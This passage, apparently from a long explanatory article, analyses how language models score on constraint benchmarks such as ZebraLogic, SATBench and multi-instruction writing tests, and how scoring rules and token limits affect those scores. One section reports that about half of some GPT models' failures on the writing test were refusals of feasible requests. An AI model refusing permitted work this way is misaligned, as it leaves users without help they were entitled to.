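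| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 32.6 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 31.7 | 50.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.8 | 10.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 24.9 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.8 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.1 | 41.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 13.7 |

The first four models are reasoning models and the rest are ordinary chat models. Both kinds did worse on larger puzzles, but the chat models' accuracy collapsed at much smaller sizes. Most models struggled once a puzzle had more than about ten million possible grids, roughly the number for four houses and five attributes, or once Z3 ran into more than 20 conflicts while solving it. Lin and colleagues named this decline the "curse of complexity".

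The test conditions favored o1 over DeepSeek-R1. The other models used greedy decoding, but o1 did not allow it, so the researchers ran o1 three times and took the best result. The paper does not specify whether they kept the best of three complete runs, which probably gave o1 only a small advantage, or the best of three answers to each puzzle, which could have given it a much larger one. R1 still scored slightly higher than o1 on Small and Medium puzzles.

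The share of cells o1 got right (78.7%) is lower than the share of puzzles it got right (81.0%) because larger puzzles count for more in the cell score. X-Large puzzles are a fifth of the benchmark but contain 36% of its cells, so failures on them lower the cell score more than the puzzle score.

### How much of the drop comes from the scoring?

All-or-nothing scoring makes large puzzles look harder even if a model is as accurate on each cell as it is in small ones. Suppose each cell is right with probability 95%, independently of the others. All 9 cells of a 3 × 3 puzzle would be right 63% of the time (0.95⁹), but all 36 cells of a 6 × 6 puzzle only 16% of the time (0.95³⁶). The same formula, pⁿ, describes how errors build up along a chain of inferences.

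Actual scores fell faster than this. In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 62.5% of the 3 × 3 puzzles, almost exactly what 95% reliability per cell would produce. At the same reliability, it would have solved about 43% of the 4 × 4 puzzles, which have 16 cells, but it solved 10% (four out of 40).

The grouped scores give a similar result for o1. Small puzzles have about eight cells on average and X-Large puzzles have 29. If o1 had been as reliable per cell on X-Large puzzles as on Small ones, it would have solved about 90% of them rather than 42.5%. So the scoring makes accuracy fall faster as puzzles grow, but individual cells also became harder to get right.

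The cells in a grid depend on each other. Putting Peter in the wrong house also displaces whoever belongs there, so a grid that uses each value once can't contain exactly one error. The error can then spread to other attributes through the clues. Errors therefore cluster in the same puzzles, so fewer puzzles fail under all-or-nothing scoring than if errors were independent. GPT-4o got 50.3% of all cells right. If its errors had been spread evenly and independently, it would have solved only about 6% of even the smallest puzzles, which have four cells. It solved 80.0% of the Small group.

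Most of GPT-4o's failed grids were far from correct, so its strict score does not hide many that were nearly right. The puzzles it solved contain about 18% of the benchmark's cells, so the other 32 percentage points of its cell score must come from puzzles it failed. This means it got roughly 40% of the cells in those puzzles right. A random grid would get just over 20% right on puzzles of Medium size and above, so GPT-4o had made some progress on the puzzles it failed.

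### Larger models

Lin and colleagues next tried to overcome the drop, starting with larger models. On Small puzzles, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 39.4%, compared with 67.8% at 70 billion and 81.3% at 405 billion. On Medium puzzles, the same models scored 0.7%, 10.4% and 22.5%. The two larger models both scored 1.5% on Large puzzles, and no Llama model in the table solved an X-Large puzzle. They conclude that extra size helps mainly when there are fewer than about a million possible grids.

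A score of 1.5% is only three puzzles out of 200, though, and scores this close to zero would not reveal a moderate improvement. The 405-billion model got 45.8% of cells right, and the 70-billion model 28.0%. Only about five points of this difference come from the additional puzzles the larger model solved. It therefore seems to have got further on puzzles that both models failed, although some of the difference may come from answers in the wrong format.

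### More attempts

Another approach was to let a model try each puzzle many times. The researchers drew 128 answers from GPT-4o for each puzzle and counted how often at least one of them was right:

| GPT-4o, accuracy (%) | All puzzles | Small | Medium | Large | X-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 31.7 | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| At least one right answer among 32 | 60.3 | 98.4 | 81.1 | 28.0 | 2.5 |
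| At least one right answer among 128 | 69.1 | 99.7 | 92.9 | 49.0 | 7.0 |
| Majority vote among 32 | 38.0 | 84.1 | 34.3 | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| Majority vote among 128 | 37.6 | 84.7 | 32.1 | 7.5 | 0.0 |

Some successes on Small puzzles could be luck. For a puzzle with 216 possible grids, 128 random guesses would include the solution 45% of the time. Large puzzles have more than a million possible grids, so random guessing would almost never work, and the rise from 2.5% to 49.0% means GPT-4o could sometimes reason its way to the right answer.

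The model's chance of success must have varied greatly between puzzles. If it had been 2.5% per attempt on every Large puzzle, the model would have solved about 96% of them at least once in 128 attempts. It seems to have had a fair chance on about half of these puzzles and almost none on the rest.

Reaching 69.1% requires a way to pick out the right answer. Majority voting scored only 37.6% with 128 samples, slightly lower than with 32. In this version of voting, each entry in a grid earned points according to how many of the sampled grids contained it, and the grid with the most points won. Voting fails when the right grid appears only once or twice and wrong ones share many of the same entries. A reward model, a model trained to rate answers, scored 33.9% when it chose among 32 samples.

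Lin and colleagues treat the 69.1% as a theoretical ceiling that can be reached only by knowing the answer. But the clues in these puzzles are enough to identify the right grid, because only that grid satisfies them all. In principle, GPT-4o could have checked each of its grids against the ten or so clues and rejected any that broke one.

### Checking its own work

GPT-4o was not good at checking its own answers, however. The researchers told it that its answer might be wrong and asked it to find and correct any mistakes. Accuracy rose from 31.7% to 33.0%, then fell to 32.1% when they asked again.

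In another version, the model was told truthfully whether its answer was right and, if it was wrong, had to re-examine the clues and try again. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 34.8%, correcting only about 31 of its 683 wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini improved from 20.1% to 22.3% with the same help.

### Longer reasoning

The last test concerned the length of a model's reasoning. GPT-4o wrote an average of 544 tokens per puzzle, while o1-preview used about 5,350 hidden reasoning tokens and solved far more puzzles. Giving GPT-4o 128 attempts at each puzzle took about twelve times as many tokens as a single answer from o1-preview. Even with perfect selection among those attempts, GPT-4o solved slightly fewer puzzles overall (69.1% compared with 71.4%) and far fewer X-Large puzzles (7.0% compared with 17.0%).

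o1-preview also adjusted its effort to the puzzle. Up to 20 Z3 conflicts, it used about 400 hidden tokens per conflict, or some 8,000 tokens for a puzzle with 20. Above 30 conflicts the number of tokens levelled off. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model may have reached its maximum reasoning capacity for its size. A learned habit of stopping at a certain length would produce the same plateau, and further training could change that.

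The researchers could see only the model's final explanations and short summaries of its hidden reasoning. The summaries sometimes described the model finding a contradiction, dropping an assumption and returning to the clues, which the researchers hardly ever saw in GPT-4o's reasoning. The final explanations were often incomplete on larger puzzles. In one, the model ruled out houses 1, 4 and 5 for Bob and correctly concluded that he lived in house 3, but the explanation did not prove this because it never mentioned house 2.

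This comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning length, because o1 and GPT-4o also differ in training. The prompt may have widened the gap too, by leading chat models to keep their reasoning short. Its worked example was an easy puzzle with three houses and two attributes, solved in six sentences.

### Later scores on the same puzzles

In the abstract of the February version, Lin and colleagues took the drop as a sign of "inherent constraints" on the models' reasoning, which they changed to "fundamental constraints" in the conference version. They are more hopeful in the paper itself, where they attribute part of the failure to too little computation while answering and recommend training models to reason explicitly, step by step.

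Newer models soon did much better. By May 2025, Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, had a model with only 4 billion parameters that scored 81.0%, the same as o1 (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). In July, Qwen reported 95.0% for Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507, along with scores for several other chat models. Meituan, another Chinese company, later reported 89.3% for its own chat model in the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) and compared seven reasoning models in *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025).

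| Model | Kind | Accuracy (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, earlier version | Chat mode | 37.7 | Qwen |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | Chat | 52.6 | Qwen |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | Chat | 83.4 | Qwen |
| Kimi K2 | Chat | 89.0 | Qwen |
| LongCat-Flash | Chat | 89.3 | *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507 | Chat | 95.0 | Qwen |
| GLM-4.5 | Reasoning | 90.9 | *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* |
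| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 92.4 | *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 92.7 | *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* |
| o3 | Reasoning | 94.3 | *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking | Reasoning | 95.5 | *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Reasoning | 96.1 | *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking-2507 | Reasoning | 97.5 | *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* |

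The highest score, 97.5%, comes from Meituan's test of a competitor's model, which beat Meituan's own, so deliberate inflation is unlikely. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a self-reported 97.3% for another Alibaba model, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) does not include ZebraLogic among its text benchmarks, so it does not confirm this figure.

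The developers may have used different prompts from Lin and colleagues, but they seem to have kept the same strict scoring. The Qwen3 report gives Llama-3.1-8B 12.8%, the same share of puzzles it solved in the original study, where its cell accuracy was 13.7%. The benchmark's official leaderboard had fallen behind by then, and in June 2026 its top score was still 91.7%, for o3-mini.

Developers give only overall scores, but these are enough to calculate a model's minimum score on the largest puzzles. Qwen3-235B-Thinking-2507 scored 97.5% on 1,000 puzzles, so it failed 25. Even if all 25 were among the 200 X-Large puzzles, it solved the other 175, or 87.5%. The same calculation gives at least 75% for Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507 and at least 63.5% for GPT-5, compared with o1's 42.5%.

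The original drop was therefore not an inherent limit of language models, at least for puzzles of up to six houses and six attributes. Size alone does not explain the improvement, because the earlier Qwen chat version scored 37.7% and the later one scored 95.0%, although both have 235 billion parameters.

### The effect of longer answers

The Qwen3 models offer a cleaner test of longer reasoning than comparing o1 with GPT-4o, because the same model can run with thinking on or off. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 35.2% to 81.0% and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 26.7% to 84.8%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 30.3% with thinking on, close to Llama-3.1-405B's 32.6%.

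Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507 can also reason at length within its answer, although Qwen describes it as a non-thinking model. The term means only that the model does not produce a separate block of thinking first. Qwen recommends allowing 16,384 tokens for most questions, about thirty times what GPT-4o used per puzzle in the original study.

What happens when such models have less room is visible in a test by Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*. They ran smaller Qwen3 models, with 30 billion parameters, on ZebraLogic and cut off each answer at 4,096 tokens:

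| Accuracy (%), 4,096-token limit | All puzzles | Small | Medium | Large | X-Large | Single cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 70.9 | 99.4 | 95.7 | 55.0 | 6.5 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 35.5 | 92.2 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.1 |

These figures look like a new case of the curse of complexity. The thinking model did worse than the other one, and Skaisgiris and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning may have led it to dwell on irrelevant details and become confused.

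The cell scores suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the models ran out of tokens before they finished. This limit hurts a model more the longer it reasons. The puzzles that the instruct model solved contain about 54% of all cells, and its cell accuracy was 54.3%. For the thinking model, the two figures are about 20% and 19.1%. The failed puzzles therefore contributed almost no correct cells, although random guessing would have got about a fifth of them right. Most of these failures must have been missing or unreadable grids rather than wrong ones, which running out of tokens would explain.

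### Training on similar puzzles

Longer answers alone do not explain why the newer chat models solve these puzzles so well, or where they learned to write such answers. The models may have trained on the benchmark's own questions, but access restrictions make this less likely. *Logic.py* (2025), which has a model write a program for a solver instead of solving the puzzle itself, reports that researchers have to request access to a private dataset to run the evaluation.

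Training on similar puzzles is much easier. With *MultiZebraLogic*, Bruun (2025) published code that generates house puzzles and that others can adapt to new languages and themes. Skaisgiris and colleagues wrote their own generator from the public description of the one used for ZebraLogic. Such a program can supply unlimited puzzles with answers that a computer can check, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning.

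Qwen has not said whether it trained its models on house puzzles, but it does train them on related material. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists logical reasoning among the reinforcement learning tasks, which have solutions that rules or programs can check. It also says that an earlier training stage included logical reasoning problems, in text that closely resembled the data for Qwen3.

Training of this kind can produce large gains. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train four small models on logic problems. A solver checked each step and rewarded those that followed from the clues and added something new. Accuracy on ZebraLogic rose by up to 49.7 percentage points, close to the 57-point gap between the two Qwen chat versions. The step-by-step rewards raised accuracy by up to 15.4 points more than the best alternative that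 rewarded only final answers.

A model that has practised on thousands of house puzzles and can solve new ones has learned a real skill, but that skill may be narrower than the "logical reasoning" the benchmark is supposed to measure. In Meituan's comparison, Qwen3-235B-Thinking-2507 had the highest score on ZebraLogic but scored only 2.0% on a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, while o3 scored 94.3% on ZebraLogic and 70.0% on the Sudoku puzzles. High scores on standard house puzzles also don't show how well a model would handle altered or unsolvable ones.

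### Beyond six houses

The drop may also reappear on larger puzzles. Skaisgiris and colleagues created ZebraExtreme, a set of 400 puzzles with seven or eight houses and five to ten attributes. The largest have 80 cells and about 10⁴⁶ possible grids. A model with an independent 99% chance of getting each cell right would solve 45% of puzzles of that size.

With a limit of 30,720 tokens, Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved two of the 400 puzzles and Qwen3-30B-Thinking solved five. The instruct model filled in 14.6% of cells correctly, about as many as a random grid would get right. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used up its tokens on every puzzle without giving a solution. All the models in this test had 20 to 30 billion parameters, so the results do not show how the strongest current models would do.

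## Does the drop appear on other constraint problems?

By the end of 2025 the best models solved nearly every ZebraLogic puzzle, but accuracy still falls steeply on other constraint problems. On some of these, as on ZebraLogic, newer models handle more constraints before accuracy falls. In a few tests, accuracy falls at nearly the same point from one model to the next. Other failures occur because a familiar puzzle has been reworded or a problem has no solution, and have little to do with the number of constraints.

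### A famous puzzle with new nouns

The best-known house puzzles, "Einstein" and "Zebra", each have five houses and five attributes. Many websites print their solutions, so a model may remember the answer. To test this, Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, rewrote each clue in symbols, so that "the dog owner drinks coffee" became A = B, and then replaced the letters with different nouns, keeping the logic the same. In some versions they replaced between one and five whole categories, for instance beverages with hobbies. In another they kept the categories but changed every item, so that a yellow house became azure. They scored models on the share of cells filled in correctly. Random placement averages 20%.

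GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were almost perfect on the original Einstein puzzle, but both scored close to 20% when all five categories, or every item within them, were replaced. DeepSeek-R1 did well with up to two new categories and worse with more. On partly changed puzzles, it filled in the rows with the original nouns perfectly and made its mistakes in the new rows. This suggests that it remembered the original solution, because the old rows would be no easier if it were working from the clues.

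The new nouns probably lowered scores mainly by removing an unfair advantage, rather than by making the puzzle harder. A puzzle of this size has (5!)⁵, or about 25 billion, possible grids, which puts it in ZebraLogic's X-Large group. GPT-4o solved 0.5% of that group and R1 28.5%. Beyer and Reed found that open models did about as well on the reworded puzzles as on newly generated ones of the same size. The low scores are therefore roughly what these models achieve on any unfamiliar five-house puzzle, and the near-perfect score on the original needs explaining.

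Each of these results averages only three attempts. On the version of the Einstein puzzle with new items in the old categories, R1's average was above chance because of one good attempt; the other two were poor. R1 was also the newest model tested. Later models that score above 90% on ZebraLogic can't be doing so by remembering two famous puzzles.

### Puzzles that have no solution

If a model treats every puzzle as solvable, it may give a solution to one that has none. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 house puzzles with a solution and 100 without. The prompt told them to write "unsolvable" if they believed a puzzle had no solution, and also let them say that a puzzle was beyond their capabilities.

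| Model | Solvable puzzles solved (%) | Unsolvable puzzles recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 94.5 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 48.0 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.0 | 36.0 |

The right-hand column means little by itself, since a model that always wrote "unsolvable" would score 100%. Qwen3-4B may have come close to that, since it recognised 69% of the unsolvable puzzles but solved only 2% of the others. Overusing that answer could also account for part of GPT-5.1's 91%. Peng and colleagues do not report how often each model called a solvable house puzzle unsolvable.

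The left-hand column is also odd, because Qwen3-4B did worse than its smaller sibling even though Qwen reported 81.0% for it on ZebraLogic. The puzzles may have been larger (the paper does not give their size), or the option to reject a puzzle may have led models to give up. DeepSeek-V3.2 is the only model in the table that clearly did well on both halves, so at least one 2025 model could recognise impossible puzzles.

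Contradictions were much harder to notice in mathematics than in puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro solved 95.0% of a set of competition problems but recognised only 21.2% of the versions that Peng and colleagues had made impossible. On their mazes, number games, network puzzles and shading puzzles, it recognised at least 90% of the impossible versions. One of the competition problems concerns the greatest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever any one of its digits is changed to 1. That number is 5694. The problem asks for the sum of the quotient and remainder when it is divided by 1,000, which is 5 + 694 = 699. The altered version adds that the number and the sum leave the same remainder when divided by 7, but the remainders are 3 and 6. A model that answers 699 has done all the difficult mathematics and ignored one false statement. In an impossible maze, by contrast, searching for a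 path reveals that there is none.

A model can even get better at solving problems while getting worse at recognising unsolvable ones. When Peng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model only on solvable problems, its accuracy on solvable test problems rose from 15.9% to 39.6%, but the share of unsolvable ones it recognised fell from 34.6% to 4.1%.

### Satisfiable or unsatisfiable?

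The most general form of this question is Boolean satisfiability (SAT). A SAT problem has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several statements to hold. The solver must decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. For *SATBench*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to turn 2,100 of these problems, each with 4 to 50 clauses, into stories.

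One story is about three musicians:

1. Carol performs in rock.
2. Either Bob does not perform in jazz or Alice does.
3. Alice does not perform in jazz.
4. Either Carol does not perform in rock or Bob performs in jazz.

Carol performs in rock, so clause 4 requires Bob to perform in jazz. Clause 2 then requires Alice to perform in jazz, which clause 3 forbids. The conditions are therefore unsatisfiable.

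Accuracy fell as the number of clauses grew, and on the longest problems it differed greatly between the two possible answers:

| Accuracy (%) | 4–19 clauses, average | 31–50 clauses, satisfiable | 31–50 clauses, unsatisfiable | 31–50 clauses, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 97.6 | 91.1 | 65.0 | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.5 | 71.4 | 83.6 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.5 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 72.3 |
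| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91.1 | 82.5 | 42.1 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 81.1 | 18.9 | 50.0 |

Wei and colleagues stress that even the strongest model, o4-mini, scored only 65.0% on long unsatisfiable problems, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. But R1 scored 83.6% on the same problems. The two models were about equally good at telling satisfiable problems from unsatisfiable ones, and differed mainly in which answer they favoured when unsure. At the extreme, GPT-4o answered "satisfiable" on 81.1% of the long satisfiable problems and 81.1% of the long unsatisfiable ones, so its answers gave no information about which problems were satisfiable.

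The researchers suggest that unsatisfiable problems are harder because the solver may have to rule out every possible assignment, while a single working assignment proves a problem satisfiable. This is true of SAT in general, but it does not fit the two DeepSeek models, which did better on the unsatisfiable problems. A preference for one answer explains at least part of the difference between results on the two kinds of problem.

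Some correct labels also came with wrong reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly labelled 83.0% of the satisfiable problems, but gave a working assignment for only 46.1%. When only answers with sound support were counted, R1 scored 76.2% over the whole benchmark and o4-mini 73.7%. GPT-4o did this marking, and its verdicts were correct in 93% of the cases people checked.

### Why some problems are harder than others of the same size

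A long SAT problem is not necessarily a hard one. In the version called 3-SAT, every clause has exactly three alternatives, so a random assignment violates a given clause with probability 1/8. With n variables and m random clauses, the expected number of assignments that satisfy everything is

2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ

For 20 variables, which have about a million possible assignments, this gives:

| Clauses | Clauses per variable | Expected number of solutions |
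|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | About 5,000 |
| 85 | 4.25 | About 12 |
| 160 | 8 | About 0.0006 |

With few clauses, solutions are so common that a solver can make almost any choices and still succeed. With very many clauses, there is almost certainly no solution, but contradictions appear after the solver has set only a few variables, and each one eliminates a large part of the search space. The hardest problems lie in between, where solutions are rare or absent and a wrong choice often leads to a contradiction only after many more choices, so the solver has to backtrack repeatedly.

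Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, put the hardest ratio at about 4.26 clauses per variable. This is also where random 3-SAT problems switch from almost always having a solution to almost never having one. The switch becomes sharper as the number of variables grows, and researchers call it a phase transition. The average number of solutions per problem falls below one only when the ratio passes ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. The real threshold is lower because some problems near 4.26 have many solutions, which raises the average, while others have none.

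A problem can therefore be hard because it is long or because its ratio of clauses to variables falls in the hard range. SATBench mainly varies length. Its problems average 20.6 clauses and 35.8 variables, or about 0.6 clauses per variable. The 3-SAT threshold does not apply directly, since SATBench's clauses vary in length, but the musicians' story shows that an unsatisfiable problem may need little search, because every step in it is forced. On such problems, accuracy may fall as much because models lose track of a long text as because they have trouble backtracking.

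Utsho and colleagues also tested models on SAT, but they report results by overall difficulty rather than by ratio. Their scores therefore do not show whether language models struggle most at the same ratio as ordinary solvers.

### Limits that move with newer models

SAT was one of nine puzzles in that study, which appeared in April 2026. The others included Sudoku, graph colouring, planning puzzles such as Tower of Hanoi, and number puzzles such as SEND + MORE = MONEY, in which each letter stands for a different digit. Each had at least five levels of difficulty, and a program accepted only fully correct answers.

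All six models solved SAT at the first two levels. Most failed from the third level on, but GPT-5 Pro solved every level up to the sixth. In graph colouring, the solver gives each point in a network a colour so that no two linked points match. The models generally did well up to level 3, and only GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed accurate at the middle levels. Across all nine puzzles, GPT-5 Pro was correct about 80% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually failed at much lower levels on puzzles with dense constraints.

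The models' ranking varied by puzzle. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube level, although it failed early on several other puzzles. Only Gemini 3 Pro passed level 4 of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs, and no model passed level 5.

Sudoku is the exception to the pattern of moving limits. Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved even the easiest level, and no model solved a harder one. Yet o3, an older model, solved 70.0% of the hard Sudoku puzzles in Meituan's comparison. The required answer format may explain the low scores. Models had to return the grid as a string of 81 characters, and the checker rejected any answer with a formatting error, so a single missing digit would make a solved puzzle count as a failure. The study also appears to have used very few problems at each level, which makes each result uncertain.

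A writing test gives stronger evidence that the limit moves. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) asked 15 models to write texts that each had to follow 1 to 12 instructions. One prompt asks for an essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". The test used 36 types of instruction, all checked by programs, and a text passed only if it followed every instruction in its prompt.

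The break point in this test is the smallest number of instructions at which a model's success rate falls below 50%:

| Family | Break point of each model |
|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5.2: 2; GPT-5.4 Pro: 3; GPT-5.5: 7 |
| Claude | Sonnet 4.5: 2; Opus 4.6: 3; Opus 4.7: 6 |
| Gemini | 3.1 Flash-Lite: 3; 3.1 Pro: 4 |
| Llama | 3.1 70B: 2; 3.1 405B: 2; 4 Maverick: 2 |

The GPT and Claude limits rose quickly between closely numbered versions, though the first step in the Claude row also moves from a mid-sized model to a larger one. This study dates from August 2026, so its newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, predate that autumn's releases.

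Part of the rise comes from fewer refusals rather than greater ability. Refusals made up about half of the failures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro, although all of those requests were feasible. The share was 17% for GPT-5.5 and below 1% for the Llama models. Leaving out refusals would raise GPT-5.2's overall success rate from 18.8% to about 32% and GPT-5.5's from 64.2% to about 68%, narrowing the gap between them from about 45 percentage points to about 36.

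Vasileva also wrote 444 impossible requests, such as avoiding the letter "e" while including the word "telephone", and excluded them from the main scores. When a required word contained a banned letter, models included the word 73% of the time and never obeyed the ban.

The break point also depends on how many tokens a model may write. Raising the limit for Claude Opus 4.7 from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens moved it from tenth place to second. A higher limit raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's break point from 3 to 5. A low limit also seems to have hurt Qwen3-30B-Thinking on ZebraLogic.

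### Does accuracy fall suddenly?

Both Vasileva and Utsho and colleagues describe the fall as a phase transition, or as something close to one. In Vasileva's results, the share of texts that follow all k instructions, taken over all the models, is close to

e^(−0.376k)

Each added instruction thus removes about 31% of the remaining successes. The decline is steep, but performance doesn't change abruptly at any point, and the 50% line that defines the break point is a convention. Vasileva notes that separate chances of failure on each instruction are enough to produce this decline, whereas the transition in SAT requires the constraints to interact.

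The average success rate per instruction fell gradually, from about 71% with one instruction to 41% with eight. Models followed all eight instructions 5.7% of the time. If every model had an independent 41% chance of following each instruction, the rate would have been below 0.1% (0.41⁸). Much of the difference probably comes from averaging over strong and weak models, since a few strong ones can account for most of the complete successes. Within individual models, failures on different instructions were only weakly correlated, averaging 0.067 across pairs. The correlation was highest between instructions that depend on the same thing, such as the number of sentences.

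Compliance fell most for instructions that required the model to keep count as it wrote. When models were asked only for a certain number of paragraphs, they almost always complied, but over the whole test they did so only 40% of the time. Compliance with instructions to include particular words fell much less, from 98% to 80%.

Utsho and colleagues go further, arguing that a model carrying out an algorithm would decline gradually as problems grew, whereas one matching familiar patterns would collapse abruptly. Their own formula for errors, again pⁿ, does not support this distinction. A program with 99.9% accuracy per step would solve 90% of 100-step problems, 37% of 1,000-step problems and almost no 10,000-step problems. If each level of a puzzle needed ten times as many steps as the last, that program would seem to collapse between two levels while using the same method throughout. The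 study's steepest fall, between levels 3 and 4, may reflect the spacing of the levels as much as the models themselves.

### Limits that did not move

The three Llama models in Vasileva's test all had a break point of 2, although one has nearly six times as many parameters as another and Llama 4 Maverick belongs to a later generation. Beyer and Reed also found only a weak link between size and accuracy when they tested six open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on the 4,250 newly generated house puzzles in the second part of their benchmark. The correlation between a model's size and the share of cells it got right was 0.25, so they expected little benefit from much larger models.

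That average combines two comparisons with opposite results. Llama-3.1-70B beat the 8-billion-parameter version, getting 74% of cells right against 55% on puzzles with two houses and seven attributes, but Qwen2.5-72B did worse than Qwen2.5-7B. In the errors that Beyer and Reed examined by hand, the larger Qwen model had written a grid with no reasoning in 82% of cases, which no other model did. This suggests that it scored poorly more because it left out written reasoning than because greater size doesn't help.

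Llama-3.3-70B, the best of the six models, did little better than chance on large puzzles. It got 96% of cells right with two houses and one attribute, but 19% with seven houses and seven attributes, where random placement averages 14%. The number of houses mattered far more than the number of attributes or the type of clue. Part of this effect comes from the scoring, since a random guess is less likely to be right when there are more houses. But chance accuracy fell by only 36 points, from 50% to 14%, while the model's fell by 77.

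Results varied least on a practical engineering problem. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026) asked models to set the generators and voltages in an electricity grid to minimise cost. Generators and voltages must stay within stated limits, and the power flowing into every junction must match the power flowing out. The grids had 14, 30 or 118 junctions. The answers met about 55% to 60% of the constraints, regardless of the grid, the model or its training.

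This follows largely from the mix of constraints rather than from a fixed limit on reasoning. On the smallest grid, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model kept all its generators and 98.7% of its voltages within their limits, which only required choosing numbers from ranges given in the prompt. Balancing the power requires solving a system of nonlinear equations, and the model balanced it at just 7.5% of the junctions. The balance conditions make up about 40% of all the checks, so a model that met every simple limit and failed every balance condition would score about 60% on a grid of any size.

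The models failed the hard part even on the smallest grid, so the test has no threshold that could move. They had no calculator or solver, and Bernier and colleagues tested only models with about 8 or 32 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning that rewarded it for meeting constraints, the 8-billion-parameter model had a balance score of 6.25% on the smallest grid, slightly lower than before.

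## Do models favour short reasoning paths?

Later work sometimes retells the "greedy reasoner" finding as a preference for short reasoning paths. That phrase can stand for four separate claims about language models:

- They choose the next step without looking ahead.
- They skip steps when they write out a proof.
- They prefer the shortest proof available.
- They stop early, or cut their effort, on hard problems.

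A model can do any of these without the others. For example, it might leave out obvious steps while taking a needlessly long route, or write thousands of tokens without planning any steps.

### Choosing a step without looking ahead

The claim that models favour short reasoning paths most resembles Saparov and He's main finding, that text-davinci-002 often took misleading steps. Those steps made its path longer than necessary, which is, if anything, evidence against a preference for short paths.

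Models do seem to use the question as a crude guide. Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?*, gave four models school arithmetic problems that included unneeded facts. For a question such as how many cats Ryan has, unneeded facts about Ryan or about cats lowered accuracy more than those that mentioned neither. They infer that models pick their steps partly by matching words with the question. This helps when only the useful facts share those words, but it does not involve working out where a step will lead.

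*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) found invalid steps, repeated exploration of the same ground and unsupported conclusions in the output of reasoning models. It describes the models as wanderers rather than systematic explorers, and argues that wandering can pass for competence on simple tasks but fails quickly as problems get more complex. This fits the errors Rameshkumar and colleagues found in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which sometimes declared that no path existed after missing one of the branches at the start.

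### Skipping lines

Saparov and He found that text-davinci-002 tended to skip intermediate steps, much as people do when they explain their reasoning. Lenient marking agreed better with label accuracy than strict marking did because it accepted skipped steps, not because it accepted the extra inference rule. Skipping therefore seems to have been a common reason why strict marking rejected proofs that led to the right answer.

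The model did not copy this habit from its prompt, because the worked examples spelled out every step. It may have copied their directness, though, since every example went straight to the conclusion and none showed how to explore alternatives. However, examples that included wrong turns and recoveries hardly changed its accuracy.

A model that leaves a step out of its written proof has not necessarily skipped it in its reasoning. A model that goes from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal" may still rely on the unwritten fact that Fae is a carnivore. With real animals, it may instead remember that cats are mammals. The model isn't choosing a short proof over a long one in either case, because PrOntoQA problems never have both.

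### Do models find the shortest proof?

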